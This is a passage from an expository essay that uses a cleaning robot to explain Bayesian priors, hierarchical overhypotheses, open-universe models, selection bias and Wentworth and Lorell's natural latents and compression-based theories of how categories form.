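The robot in the running example starts with Beta(5,1), which gives a floor a 5/6 probability of being clean before it has seen any. This prior has the same effect as six floors seen earlier, five of them clean. After three clean floors and one dirty floor, the robot has Beta(8,2), so each unseen floor has an 8/10 = 0.8 probability of being clean. This estimate depends on the prior as well as the observations. A robot with the flat prior Beta(1,1) would use Laplace's rule, $(c+1)/(c+d+2)$ for $c$ clean and $d$ dirty floors, and get 4/6, or 0.67, from the same four floors.

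To find the probability that all eight unseen floors are clean, imagine the robot inspecting them one after another. Each clean floor raises its estimate for the next, so the factors grow:

$$\frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{10}{12}\cdots\frac{15}{17} = \frac{8\cdot 9}{16\cdot 17} = \frac{72}{272} \approx 0.26.$$

If the floors were independent, the probability would be 0.17. Sharing a rate also makes bad outcomes more likely. The probability that at least half of the eight floors are dirty is 0.11 with the shared rate and 0.06 without it, although the expected number of dirty floors is 1.6 in both cases. So a single probability per floor does not fully describe what the robot believes. Every row of the table gives each floor 0.8, but the rows give different probabilities for combinations of floors.

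| What the robot believes about $\theta$ | One floor clean | All eight clean | Next floor clean, after finding one dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Beta(8,2) | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Beta(0.8,0.2) | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| All floors are clean (0.8) or all are dirty (0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the lottery problem, the robot learns that at least one of the eight floors is dirty. The study floor then has a 0.73 probability of being clean under Beta(8,2), slightly below the 0.76 for independent floors.

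The shared rate also affects which doors are worth opening. Keep the earlier costs, with a trip to a room counting as a loss of 1, and let each dirty floor left overnight count as 4.5. Skipping a floor has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, so a robot that treats the floors as independent stays where it is and expects to lose 7.2 over the eight rooms. A robot with Beta(8,2) can do better by opening one door first. If that floor is clean, it stops. If it is dirty, the probability of dirt on each of the others rises to 3/11, skipping one now costs 1.23 on average, and the robot checks all seven. The expected loss of this plan is

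$$1 + 0.8\times 7\times\tfrac{2}{11}\times 4.5 + 0.2\times 7 \approx 6.98.$$

The saving is small, but it comes entirely from what one floor reveals about the others.

### What other buildings can teach the robot

Beta(5,1) was an arbitrary choice, but a robot that has worked in other buildings could have learned it. The method goes back to an example that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. The first marble from a new bag is black. One marble would normally be little evidence about a whole bag, but after the earlier bags it is reasonable to expect that all the marbles in this one are black, because of a belief that bags in general are uniform in colour. Goodman called such a belief an overhypothesis.

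Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this into a model with several levels. Each bag has its own mixture of colours. Above the bags are two quantities, $\beta$ for the average mixture across the stack and $\alpha$ for how far individual bags stray from that average. A small $\alpha$ means that each bag is nearly uniform, and a large $\alpha$ means that every bag looks much like the stack as a whole. Replace bags with buildings and marbles with floors, and let $\beta$ be the average share of clean floors. The rate in building $i$ then comes from

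$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\alpha\beta,\ \alpha(1-\beta)\big).$$

The robot's Beta(5,1) corresponds to $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 5/6$. With these values, an average of five floors in six are clean across buildings, and the proportion varies moderately from building to building.

How much $\alpha$ matters is easiest to see with two priors that have the same average. Under Beta(0.1,0.1), where $\alpha = 0.2$, nearly every building is either clean throughout or dirty throughout. Under Beta(10,10), where $\alpha = 20$, nearly every building is about half clean. Before the robot has seen anything in a new building, both priors give a floor probability 0.5 of being clean. Then it finds one dirty floor. The probability that the next floor is clean is

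$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.1+1} \approx 0.08 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{10}{10+10+1} \approx 0.48.$$

Suppose the robot thinks these two priors are equally likely. It can find out which is right by looking at two floors in each of several other buildings. Two floors in a building match (both clean or both dirty) with probability 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.92 under Beta(0.1,0.1) and 11/21 ≈ 0.52 under Beta(10,10), so each matching pair multiplies the odds in favour of Beta(0.1,0.1) by 1.75. After five buildings with matching pairs, the odds are about 16 to 1. If the robot then finds one dirty floor in a sixth building, its probability that the next floor there is clean is about 0.11, compared with 0.28 if it had not seen the other five buildings. A mismatched pair multiplies the odds by 0.175, which more than cancels the effect of three matching pairs.

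Inspecting only one floor per building would have given no evidence about whether floors in a building tend to be alike. Both priors make a single floor equally likely to be clean or dirty, so no number of single floors can distinguish between them. Kemp and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested their model on 64 marbles, drawn from bags that each held a single colour. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags made the contents of those two bags almost certain but gave only weak evidence about bags in general. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags left the model's distribution for $\alpha$ unchanged from the prior. Drawing two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the strongest evidence that bags are uniform. Likewise, a robot with time for 64 inspections should look at two floors in each of 32 buildings if its goal is to learn whether floors in a building tend to be alike.

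A model can learn about buildings in general before it learns much about any one of them. Another of these simulations again used two marbles from each of 32 bags, but 22 of the pairs were mixed. The model's estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ became fairly certain, while its estimates of each bag's contents remained uncertain. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some abstract knowledge may look innate only because children acquire it so early.

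A comparison with a model that could not learn $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shows what the upper level contributes. Both models received twenty observations from each of twenty groups, then one observation from a new group. In the first test every group was uniform, with a certain feature present in all members of half the groups and absent from the others. When the one observed member of the new group had the feature, the full model estimated that 99% of that group had it. The restricted model estimated 75%, which is what its fixed prior of Beta(0.5,0.5) gives after one such observation, (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1). In the second test every group was mixed, with the feature present in a quarter of members on average. One observation barely changed the full model's estimate, but the restricted model again estimated 75%, since data from the twenty groups could not change its prior for the new one.

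An overhypothesis can also apply to a state the agent has never encountered. Kemp and colleagues imagine drawing a single green marble from a new bag. Someone who has learned that each bag is uniform in colour will expect the rest to be green, whereas someone who has learned that each bag is all black or all white will have no idea what to expect. Similarly, a robot that finds its first waxed floor in a new building could expect the other floors there to be waxed too. But the model can make this kind of inference only because its designers gave each dimension more possible values than appear in the training data and assumed that it could recognise a new colour as a colour. A robot whose ontology has no property for floor treatment could not make the inference.

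Buildings may also come in kinds. Perhaps floors in a hospital are all alike and floors in a block of workshops are not, so that a single $\alpha$ fits neither. Kemp and colleagues extended the model to sort categories into kinds, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, without specifying the number of kinds. Before there is any evidence about a new category, the probability that it belongs to an existing kind is proportional to the number of categories already in that kind, and the probability that it starts a new kind is proportional to a constant, which they set to 0.5. If three buildings are in one kind and one is in another, a fifth building belongs to the larger kind with probability 3/4.5 ≈ 0.67, to the smaller with probability 0.22, and to a new kind with probability 0.11. The robot then revises these probabilities using what it observes in the fifth building.

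This only postpones the question of where the prior comes from, because someone must still choose a prior for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that no model of this type produces overhypotheses "out of thin air", but they argue that a simple, vague prior at the top can replace a very complicated one lower down. The robot must also treat the buildings as exchangeable, as it did the floors, which may be wrong if it has only worked in hospitals and then arrives at a garage.

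### Rooms that may not exist

All these calculations take the list of rooms as given. *Unifying Logic and Probability* shows why this matters with an example in which Bill is the father of William and of Junior. Under a database's assumptions, that different names always refer to different things and that everything has a name, Bill has exactly two children. Without those assumptions, he has at least one child and possibly many more, since "William" and "Junior" may be names for the same person and there may be children nobody has mentioned. The article calls the database's assumptions closed-universe and the alternative open-universe.

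In BLOG, the open-universe language of Milch and colleagues, a model describes how to generate possible worlds at random, using number statements to add objects. *Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) begins with a fuller version of the earlier urn program. The program picks the number of balls, again with an average of six, and makes each ball blue or green with equal probability. For each draw, it picks a ball at random, reports its colour with a 0.2 chance of error, and returns the ball to the urn. The model treats the draws as guaranteed to exist, because the observer made them, but the balls exist only if the program generates them. An observer can ask how many balls there are, or whether two draws produced the same ball.

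Suppose two draws both look blue. Before seeing the colours, the observer should assign a probability of about 0.21 to having drawn the same ball twice, which is the average of one divided by the number of balls. The chance of two blue reports is 0.5 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34 if the balls were the same and 0.25 if they were different, so the probability that they were the same rises to about 0.26. If one draw looks blue and the other green, that probability falls to about 0.14 rather than zero, because one of the reports may be wrong.

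Matching observations are much stronger evidence of a repeat when the feature is rare. In a smaller urn from KU Leuven's *Urn-ball Model with Poisson Prior*, there are between one and four balls, each number equally likely, and each ball is green with probability only 0.1. The observer draws twice, putting the ball back in between, sees green both times and makes no errors. With $N$ balls, the probability of this is

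$$P(\text{two greens} \mid N) = \frac{1}{N}\times 0.1 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\times 0.01,$$

which is 0.1 for one ball, 0.055 for two, 0.04 for three and 0.0325 for four. Dividing each figure by their sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.14 for the four possible numbers, where they had all been 0.25. The probability that both draws produced the same ball rises from 0.52 to 0.92.

If the robot has lost track of its position, the balls correspond to rooms, each draw to a visit, and each colour to the state of a floor. When the robot sees a dirty floor for the second time, it has to judge whether it is in a new room or back in the kitchen. If the room is new, Beta(8,2) becomes Beta(8,3), and the probability that each unseen floor is clean drops from 0.8 to 0.73. If it is the kitchen, the robot has learned nothing new about the rate, and the probability should stay at 0.8. *Nonparametric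 Bayesian Logic* (2012) points out that BLOG's unknown objects are automatically exchangeable, so the rate calculation also applies to generated rooms.

Number statements can also depend on other objects. *Unifying Logic and Probability* has an example with up to three geological regions and up to four houses in each, where each house is linked to the region that generated it. Even with these small limits, the model has 317,680,374 possible worlds once it includes earthquakes, burglaries and alarms. In the robot's model, corridors would generate rooms in the same way that regions generate houses.

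Such a model does not need to name a floor behind a door. The probability of a statement such as "there is a dirty floor behind the door" is the total probability of the possible worlds in which it is true. Adding "there is a floor behind the door" leaves the set of worlds unchanged, so it cannot change any conclusion. This avoids the fault that Baader and Schlechta found in Reiter's method, where the redundant sentence created a second, clean floor. Milch and colleagues do use a probabilistic form of Skolemization, but only to handle evidence.

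*Unifying Logic and Probability* reports that general-purpose inference for BLOG and similar languages was still too slow for most real applications, which needed methods designed for the specific problem. Open-universe models have also been slow to spread to other languages. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) describes a later language in which a programmer can write an open-universe model, but the language's semantics does not cover such models, and the text lists this as future work.

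### When the seen floors are not a fair sample

Suppose a building has twenty rooms, ten with open doors and ten with closed doors. The robot looks through the open doors and sees nine clean floors and one dirty one. With a uniform prior, it gives each closed room a probability of 10/12 ≈ 0.83 of having a clean floor. But people in this building shut the door when a room is a mess, and only half of the closed rooms are clean. More data of the same kind would make the error worse. If the robot had seen 100 open rooms and 90 were clean, it would predict 0.89 for closed rooms, with much more confidence.

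The calculation is correct and the assumption behind it is wrong. The robot has treated open and closed rooms as exchangeable, when it had an obvious way to tell them apart and some reason to think that the difference was connected with dirt. It needs a model of why it can see some floors and not others. Let $R$ be the odds that a clean room is open, divided by the odds that a dirty room is open. Bayes' rule then gives

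$$\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{closed})}{P(\text{dirty}\mid\text{closed})} = \frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{open})}{P(\text{dirty}\mid\text{open})}.$$

In this building, nine clean rooms are open and five are closed, while one dirty room is open and five are closed. The odds of being open are 9 to 5 for clean rooms and 1 to 5 for dirty ones, so $R = 9$. The odds that an open room is clean are 9 to 1. Dividing by $R$ gives even odds that a closed room is clean, a probability of 0.5, which is correct because five of the ten closed rooms are clean.

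The robot needs to know $R$ but cannot work it out by looking through open doors. It can see that half of the doors are closed and that nine in ten of the open rooms are clean, but every row of this table fits those facts equally well.

| $R$ | Probability that a closed room is clean |
|---|---|
| 1 (doors have nothing to do with dirt) | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.25 |

Without an assumption about $R$, the robot knows only that between nine and nineteen of the twenty floors are clean. Two robots that start with different views of $R$ can look through any number of open doors and still disagree about the floors behind the closed ones, even though robots with different priors ordinarily come to agree as they share more data.

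Modelling why something went unobserved works well when the agent has independent knowledge of the reason. In Milch's model of an airport radar, the chance that an aircraft produces a blip depends on its position and velocity, so an empty screen is stronger evidence against the presence of some aircraft than of others. The robot can treat undiscovered rooms in the same way. If it gives a thirteenth room probability 0.1, and would notice that room's door with probability 0.7 on a trip down the corridor, then after one trip without noticing it, the probability that the room exists falls to (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03.

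*Unifying Logic and Probability* describes a large-scale example of this, NET-VISA, a system for detecting nuclear tests. It infers seismic events from a network of sensors, and about 90% of the signals it receives are false alarms. In its model, the probability that a station detects an event depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Among 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% and NET-VISA missed 11.1%. The detection probabilities come from geophysics and historical records, and denser regional networks provide a check because they pick up events that the global network misses. The cleaning robot has no comparable source of information about closed rooms unless somebody opens a door.

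The reason an agent stopped observing can also be evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* discusses a researcher who is testing whether a student can tell if the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The researcher may get bored and go for a snack if the student is only guessing, so her stopping is a sign that the student was guessing. Suppose a caretaker switches the robot off after four rooms. This is no evidence about the other eight floors if his shift has ended, but if he is trying to keep the robot out of rooms he knows are filthy, the robot should lower its estimate.

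The direct remedy is to open some closed doors at random and treat closed rooms as their own category. If the robot opens four and finds two clean floors, a uniform prior gives each remaining closed room a 3/6 = 0.5 probability of having a clean floor. With only four floors, the robot should remain quite unsure of this rate, but they are at least a fair sample of closed rooms. Random choice is essential because if the robot asks the occupants to let it in, and they agree only when the room is presentable, the rooms it enters will again be cleaner than the rest.

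If the robot cannot open any closed doors in a building, it could take a value of $R$ from other buildings where it had the keys, as it did with $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This assumes that people in this building close their doors for the same reasons as people elsewhere, and that the rooms the robot is never allowed to enter are like the rooms it had keys to.

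## Where the category comes from: natural latents and compression

In the earlier cases the designer supplied the category "floor", and the robot only had to learn what floors are like. A robot that starts without the category could group its camera images and bumps in an enormous number of ways. John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the problem with pictures in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megabyte images, so learning an arbitrary way of sorting them into "dog" and "not dog" would take about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples. Yet people usually grasp what somebody means by "dog" after one to five examples, so they must have found most of the structure before they heard the word.

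### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell propose that a category holds only the information its instances share. In their opening example, Alice draws green and purple lines at random, makes a copy without the purple ones and sends it to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture needs to remember only the green lines to predict Bob's. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures.

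Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define the term with two conditions. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda).$$

Redundancy means that each part is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$, up to a small error $\epsilon$:

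$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after someone sees $X_i$, measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, an observer can learn the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any sizeable chunk of it, and once they know the temperature, looking at one chunk gives them almost no more information about another chunk far away.

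For floors, the obvious candidate is the building's rate of cleanliness. If the parts are single floors, mediation holds, because the shared-rate model makes floors independent once the rate is fixed. But redundancy fails, because seeing one clean floor hardly narrows down the rate. Four floors are not enough either. If the true rate is 0.8, the share of clean floors in a sample of $n$ has a standard error of

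$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}},$$

which is 0.2 for 4 floors and 0.04 for 100. Two separate groups of four floors contain the same number of clean ones only 36% of the time. Two groups of 100 will usually both have between 72 and 88.

The parts therefore have to be large groups of floors. Wentworth and Lorell do the same with dogs. Any particular dog may have three legs, so they use separate random groups of a thousand or ten thousand dogs each as the parts, and any one group shows that dogs usually have four. Similarly, the category "floor" includes the approximate fraction of floors that are clean, rather than the property "clean". By contrast, practically every floor bears weight, so examining one floor is nearly enough to learn that floors do.

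The rate becomes a better approximation to a natural latent gradually as the batches grow, with no threshold number of floors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of tossing a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asking whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the answer. The same calculation gives 0.77 bits for two batches of three floors, asking whether most are clean, and 0.92 bits for two single floors. Small batches still have something in common, but the rate is a very poor approximation to a natural latent over them.

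The running example has only twelve rooms. Split into two groups of six, they give estimates with a standard error of 0.16 each, so the robot has to learn about floors from many buildings. If floors in one building tend to be alike, it should also put different buildings in different groups, or the groups will share facts about a particular building as well as about floors. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar allowance for closely related dogs.

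Storing the exact tally of clean floors breaks mediation because knowing the total makes each floor evidence about the others, as with the landlord who guarantees exactly one dirty floor. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this point with rolls of a die. Instead of the tally, it uses a value for the rate drawn at random from the agent's probability distribution given the observations. This adds a little noise, which hides the exact count but leaves the rate nearly as accurate.

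A reader of that essay worried that redundancy allows only universal generalisations, because nobody could learn a statistical difference between men and women by meeting one of each. The reply was that an average over a big sample hardly changes if one person is left out. This is a weaker form of redundancy, in which the latent can still be recovered when any single part is left out. It avoids the somewhat artificial division into groups, but the proofs give looser bounds on the error.

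### When two agents can translate

The main theorem is about agents that may use different latents to describe the same world. Suppose two robots clean the same large hospital. Let $X_1$ be everything they could observe about floors in the east wing and $X_2$ the same for the west wing. The theorem requires that the robots agree on this division, that they assign the same probabilities to these observations, and that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given either robot's latent. Under these conditions, the first robot's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever latent the second uses, if and only if the first robot's latent is natural. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they hold the same information even if they encode it differently.

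Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. In information theory, which *Stability of Natural Latents in Information-Theoretic Terms* uses for an alternative proof, the exact case of the central step is short. Let $\Lambda'$ be a latent that either wing reveals, and let $\Lambda$ be any latent that makes the wings independent. Then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=0,$$

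where $I$ is the information that two variables share. The inequality holds because $\Lambda'$ is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, so it cannot share more with itself than the wings share with each other. Anyone who knows $\Lambda$ therefore has no uncertainty left about $\Lambda'$.

Only a natural latent comes with the guarantee. If the second robot keeps a complete record of the east wing, the wings are independent given that record, because it leaves nothing about the east wing unknown. The guarantee then requires the first robot's latent to be a function of the east wing alone. By the same argument, the latent must also be a function of the west wing alone, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

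So if the first robot stores a rate of cleanliness, the second robot's model contains that rate too, even if no variable is labelled that way. The theorem gives no method for finding it, and Wentworth and Lorell grant that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Small failures of mediation and redundancy cause only small failures of translation. In the coin example, the bound is about 0.12 bits. However, Wentworth and Lorell have no satisfactory treatment of agents whose predictions differ slightly, and the predictions of two robots that have learned from different floors practically always will.

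The theorem also leaves open whether agents form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue less formally that they do. Any latent that makes the parts independent contains the natural latent, so an agent that wants to keep everything relevant but has little memory should tend to keep only the natural latent. They admit that this argument doesn't explain the category of dogs. The genome that dogs have in common takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody can memorise or learn by looking at a dog. People still benefit from modelling dogs as independent given a set of general facts, most of which they don't know, and Wentworth and Lorell list why this is so as an open research question.

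### Floors in general and the study floor

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, another writer's explanation of this work, points out that "balls in general" and "this ball" are both latents. Nobody observes the general concept, and the brain infers even a ball in plain view from patches of colour and pressure. Floors involve at least three separate latents, which are the general properties of floors, whether a particular room has a floor, and the state of that floor. A robot outside a closed door can know the first two but not the third.

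| Latent | Parts that share it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General properties of the category | Large groups of floors | About 80% of floors are clean |
| Membership of the category | Different features of one surface | This surface is a floor |
| State of one instance | Patches of one floor, or one floor at different times | The study floor is five metres long |

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the last row with a wooden chair. Its parts move together, so anyone who knows its shape can use the position of one leg to locate the rest. The chair's position and orientation are therefore a natural latent over its parts at one moment. Its shape is a natural latent over the chair at different times.

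Dirt on a floor often has no such latent. In Hess's test most of the flour was near a desk and a cabinet, so his Roomba would have learned little about the rest of the room from a clean patch by the window. Even "level" fits awkwardly, because the height of one point is no evidence about whether the floor slopes, although on a flat surface three points that are not in a line are enough to determine the slope. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raises the same difficulty about the atoms in a dog, almost any one of which could just as well belong to a cat.

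One of the essay's authors replied that this was an active topic. Requiring every part to reveal the latent is too strict for everyday categories. Requiring only that the latent can still be recovered when one part is missing is too lax, because a dog is recognisable with far more than one atom missing. An intermediate rule would require most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms to reveal the latent. A counterexample to the simple version of this rule is a code that spreads a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. The code needs enormous variables, so limiting their size might fix the rule.

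### How an agent could find the clusters

Learning the general properties of floors from groups of floors is somewhat circular, since the robot must already know which surfaces are floors. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to ordinary clustering algorithms. A program starts with a guess about which points belong together, calculates the typical features of each group, reassigns every point to the group it fits best, and repeats until nothing changes. The groups and their typical features depend on each other, but usually only a few groupings are stable.

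*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* uses clustering to explain how children learn words so quickly. A child who has already found the clusters needs about one example to attach a word to the right cluster. For solid objects, the paper suggests that a noun such as "teacup" refers to a cluster of shapes, and that a verb phrase such as "free fall" refers to a cluster of movements. The agent finds the teacup category only by comparing the shapes of many objects.

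They tested the clustering part on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, which gives the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals. They ran the same algorithm twice from different starting points. The cluster labels from each run contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's label for a flower left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Their theorem had given upper limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits, although these limits leave out the difference between the two runs' predictions for new flowers.

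The test shows that the bounds can be tight enough to be informative on real data. It is weak evidence that different minds find the same categories, because both runs used the same algorithm and the same four measurements. The fitted model also assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation held by construction.

Wentworth and Lorell regard the choice of features as probably the biggest gap in their model. The robot will separate floors from tables and beds if it compares surfaces by height, hardness and extent, but it may group a brown carpet with a brown sofa if it compares them by colour. For dogs, they answer that many sets of features give the same cluster, because someone can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome. A commenter objects that anyone who thinks of looking at fur and bark already knows a good deal about dogs. The reply is that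 the pair of clustering steps solves only the circular definition, and robustness to the choice of features has to solve the separate problem of prior knowledge.

### Categories within categories

Knowing the general rate of clean floors does not satisfy mediation, because it does not make workshop floors independent of one another. If the robot knows that 80% of floors are clean and then finds a dirty workshop floor, it should expect the next workshop floor to be dirtier than average. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same objection about people, arguing that members of any subgroup share more with one another than with people in general, so a latent for "human" that satisfied mediation would have to describe every subgroup. The commenter thinks such a latent would be ugly and would not match the ordinary concept.

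Another reader gives an example in the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. Someone who lives where only firs grow will form a concept of "tree" that includes everything firs have in common, and an acacia won't fit it. A broader concept that fits both leaves out what acacias share only with other acacias, so individual acacias are not independent given that concept. The proposed solution is to have two levels, where "fir", "acacia" and "elm" are each natural latents over individual trees, and "tree" is a natural latent over those three concepts.

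An agent could build such levels from the bottom up. It would sort individual trees into sets so that the members of each set share almost nothing beyond that set's latent. Then it would sort these latents in the same way, and repeat until it reached one latent for all trees. The first pass might produce species and the next genera.

This gives an account of inheritance. If the robot learns that the room behind a door is a workshop, it can use "workshop floor" to estimate the probability of dirt and "floor" to predict that the surface will bear weight. Baader and Hollunder had to rank default rules to give the narrower category precedence. In this account, it takes precedence because it contains information about workshop floors that the broader one leaves out.

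It is less clear where a model should store a property that several categories share. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* gives the example of a thrown ball, which moves through the air as a unit. Most solid objects do too, so storing this separately for balls would be wasteful. An object can also belong to more than one category. An agent can expect an orange to roll if it classes it as a ball and to rot if it classes it as a fruit, so a useful model needs both classifications. The essay leaves open whether the structure of the world favours one arrangement of such properties or each mind arrives at its own.

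### Modular induction: categories as compression

A second proposal, modular induction, starts from the idea that categories save storage. A world model with the category "oak tree" can store what oaks have in common once and keep only a short record for each tree. The hope is that a search for the shortest description of the world would find the same categories that people use, in separate pieces that a person could inspect.

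The proposal's first test case is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some patterns, called still lifes, never change, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells. The compression scheme stores a beehive once as a prototype and replaces each copy on the grid with a pointer to it. A prototype may contain pointers to simpler prototypes, so a beehive with a tail can reuse the beehive prototype. The whole grid is the top prototype, with one instance. There are finitely many ways to compress a finite grid this way, so a program could in principle try them all and keep the smallest file.

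The scheme finds only exact repetitions. There are four ways to attach the tail to a beehive, not counting rotations, and the scheme would treat each as a separate category. It could not find "spaceship", the players' term for any pattern that moves and returns to its original form. It also could not find "oak tree" in a world made of atoms, since no two oaks match atom for atom.

To allow approximate matches, the next version uses Kolmogorov complexity. $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. If $y$ is a typical floor and $x$ is another floor, $K(x\mid y)$ should be small, because the program needs to state only the differences. A category with prototype $P$ and instances $I_1, I_2, \dots$ then costs

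$$K(P)+\sum_i\big(K(I_i\mid P)+c_i\big),$$

where $c_i$ covers information about the instance such as its position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing a floor takes 1,000 bits from scratch and 100 bits given a prototype, and that its position takes 20. Describing twelve floors separately takes 12,240 bits, while a prototype and twelve sets of differences take 1,000 + 12 × 120 = 2,440.

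So a "floor" prototype is much better than no prototype, but there is something cheaper still. Let $W$ be the whole world, and make it the only prototype and also its only instance. The cost is

$$K(W)+K(W\mid W)+c\approx K(W),$$

because a program that already has $W$ as input needs almost no further instructions to output it. Separate prototypes cannot do better, apart from small constant terms. Their descriptions and the instructions for combining them would together form a program that outputs $W$, and $K(W)$ is by definition the length of the shortest such program. One large program can reuse code for floors just as a prototype does, and it can also exploit anything that floors have in common with walls and ceilings. The search therefore returns a single category, "the world", with one instance. The proposal's author tried a number of repairs and reports that none of them worked.

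One response is that the large program would probably contain something like a "floor" subroutine anyway, because reusing code makes it shorter. Even if it does, someone would still have to find the subroutine inside the program, and modular induction was meant to lay the categories out separately.

The author's later attempt, the fuzzy hierarchy, replaces prototypes with generating functions. Each function turns a string of bits into an instance, and more typical instances need shorter strings. Given no input, a function for oak leaves would produce an average leaf, and extra bits would make it more unusual. Generating functions also exclude some false matches. A textbook on apples is close to an apple in Kolmogorov's sense, because it describes one in detail, but a function that produced both apples and textbooks would be longer than one that produced only apples.

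To prevent another collapse, each function $\Gamma_i$ must have a complexity below some limit $\theta$, although it may call any function below it in the hierarchy without paying for that function's code again. The total cost is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}K(\Gamma_i\mid\Gamma_0,\dots,\Gamma_{i-1})+\ell_{\Gamma_N}(W),$$

where the last term is the length of the input that makes the top function produce the whole world. The author has no method for choosing $\theta$, and the limit has a loophole. A short function can be an interpreter for a programming language, and its input can then be a program of any length, including the one large program that the limit was supposed to rule out. Limiting the length of inputs would make it impossible to describe a complicated object that has no simpler parts. A very low $\theta$ might exclude an interpreter in one function, but several functions could still form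 one together. The author concludes that it is probably time to drop this formal scheme, and suggests that a better one might throw away uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

A generating function for floors would be a kind of default rule that needs more bits to describe exceptions. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so if 80% of floors are clean, "clean" takes 0.32 bits and "dirty" takes 2.32. The category would again contain a rate, expressed as a difference in code length. But modular induction as it stands assumes a static world that the agent can observe completely. It describes floors the robot has seen, and the author has not extended it to floors behind closed doors.

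### Whether categories depend on the observer

Both proposals are meant to derive categories from the world rather than from the observer's interests. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay that collects examples for testing natural latents, suggests "chair" as a difficult case. Stools, rocking chairs, office chairs and aeroplane seats differ a lot physically but are united by the fact that one person can sit on them. The commenter suspects that this is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or an ideal gas.

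Wentworth and Lorell's analysis of the wooden chair explains why one chair counts as one object, but not why a stool belongs in the same category. It may also not explain the category "floor". Floors can be carpet, tile, concrete or steel grating, and they seem to belong together because people walk on them. A fly that lands on both floors and ceilings would have little use for distinguishing them.

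*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters because manufacturers build them that way. If manufacturers built enough vehicles in between, the clusters would change, but nobody can change them by thinking about the same vehicles differently. Chairs might form a cluster for a similar reason. People build them for human bodies, so seat height, seat width and strength tend to go together, and an observer that never sits down could notice the pattern. This explanation is more convincing for office chairs than for everything a person can sit on, including tree stumps and low walls.

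Goals raise the same problem in physics. Pressure is a good summary of a gas, but it seems useless to someone who wants to know where one particular molecule is. Wentworth replies that collisions quickly destroy information about a single molecule, so an observer with limited precision can predict its later position no better than pressure, temperature and volume allow. The observer's goals can only lead it to discard more information. This answers the point about goals, at least for a gas, but it also makes categories depend on what the observer can sense. A robot that detects dirt only by suction and one that sees it with a camera may well sort floors differently.

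Wentworth also argues that agents often discover what they need only later, as when a player learns the winning conditions halfway through a game, so they have reason to learn categories that serve many purposes. But there are far too many categories to learn them all. As a commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* notes, "grey dogs with three legs" has its own natural latent, and so does every other subset of dogs whose members share something. The robot could likewise learn about tiled floors, floors in north-facing rooms, or tiled floors in north-facing rooms. The mathematics describes what the members of a chosen set share, but not which set the robot should choose. The robot can choose based on its purposes. For example, a cleaning robot has more use for "floors that show dirt" than a delivery robot does.

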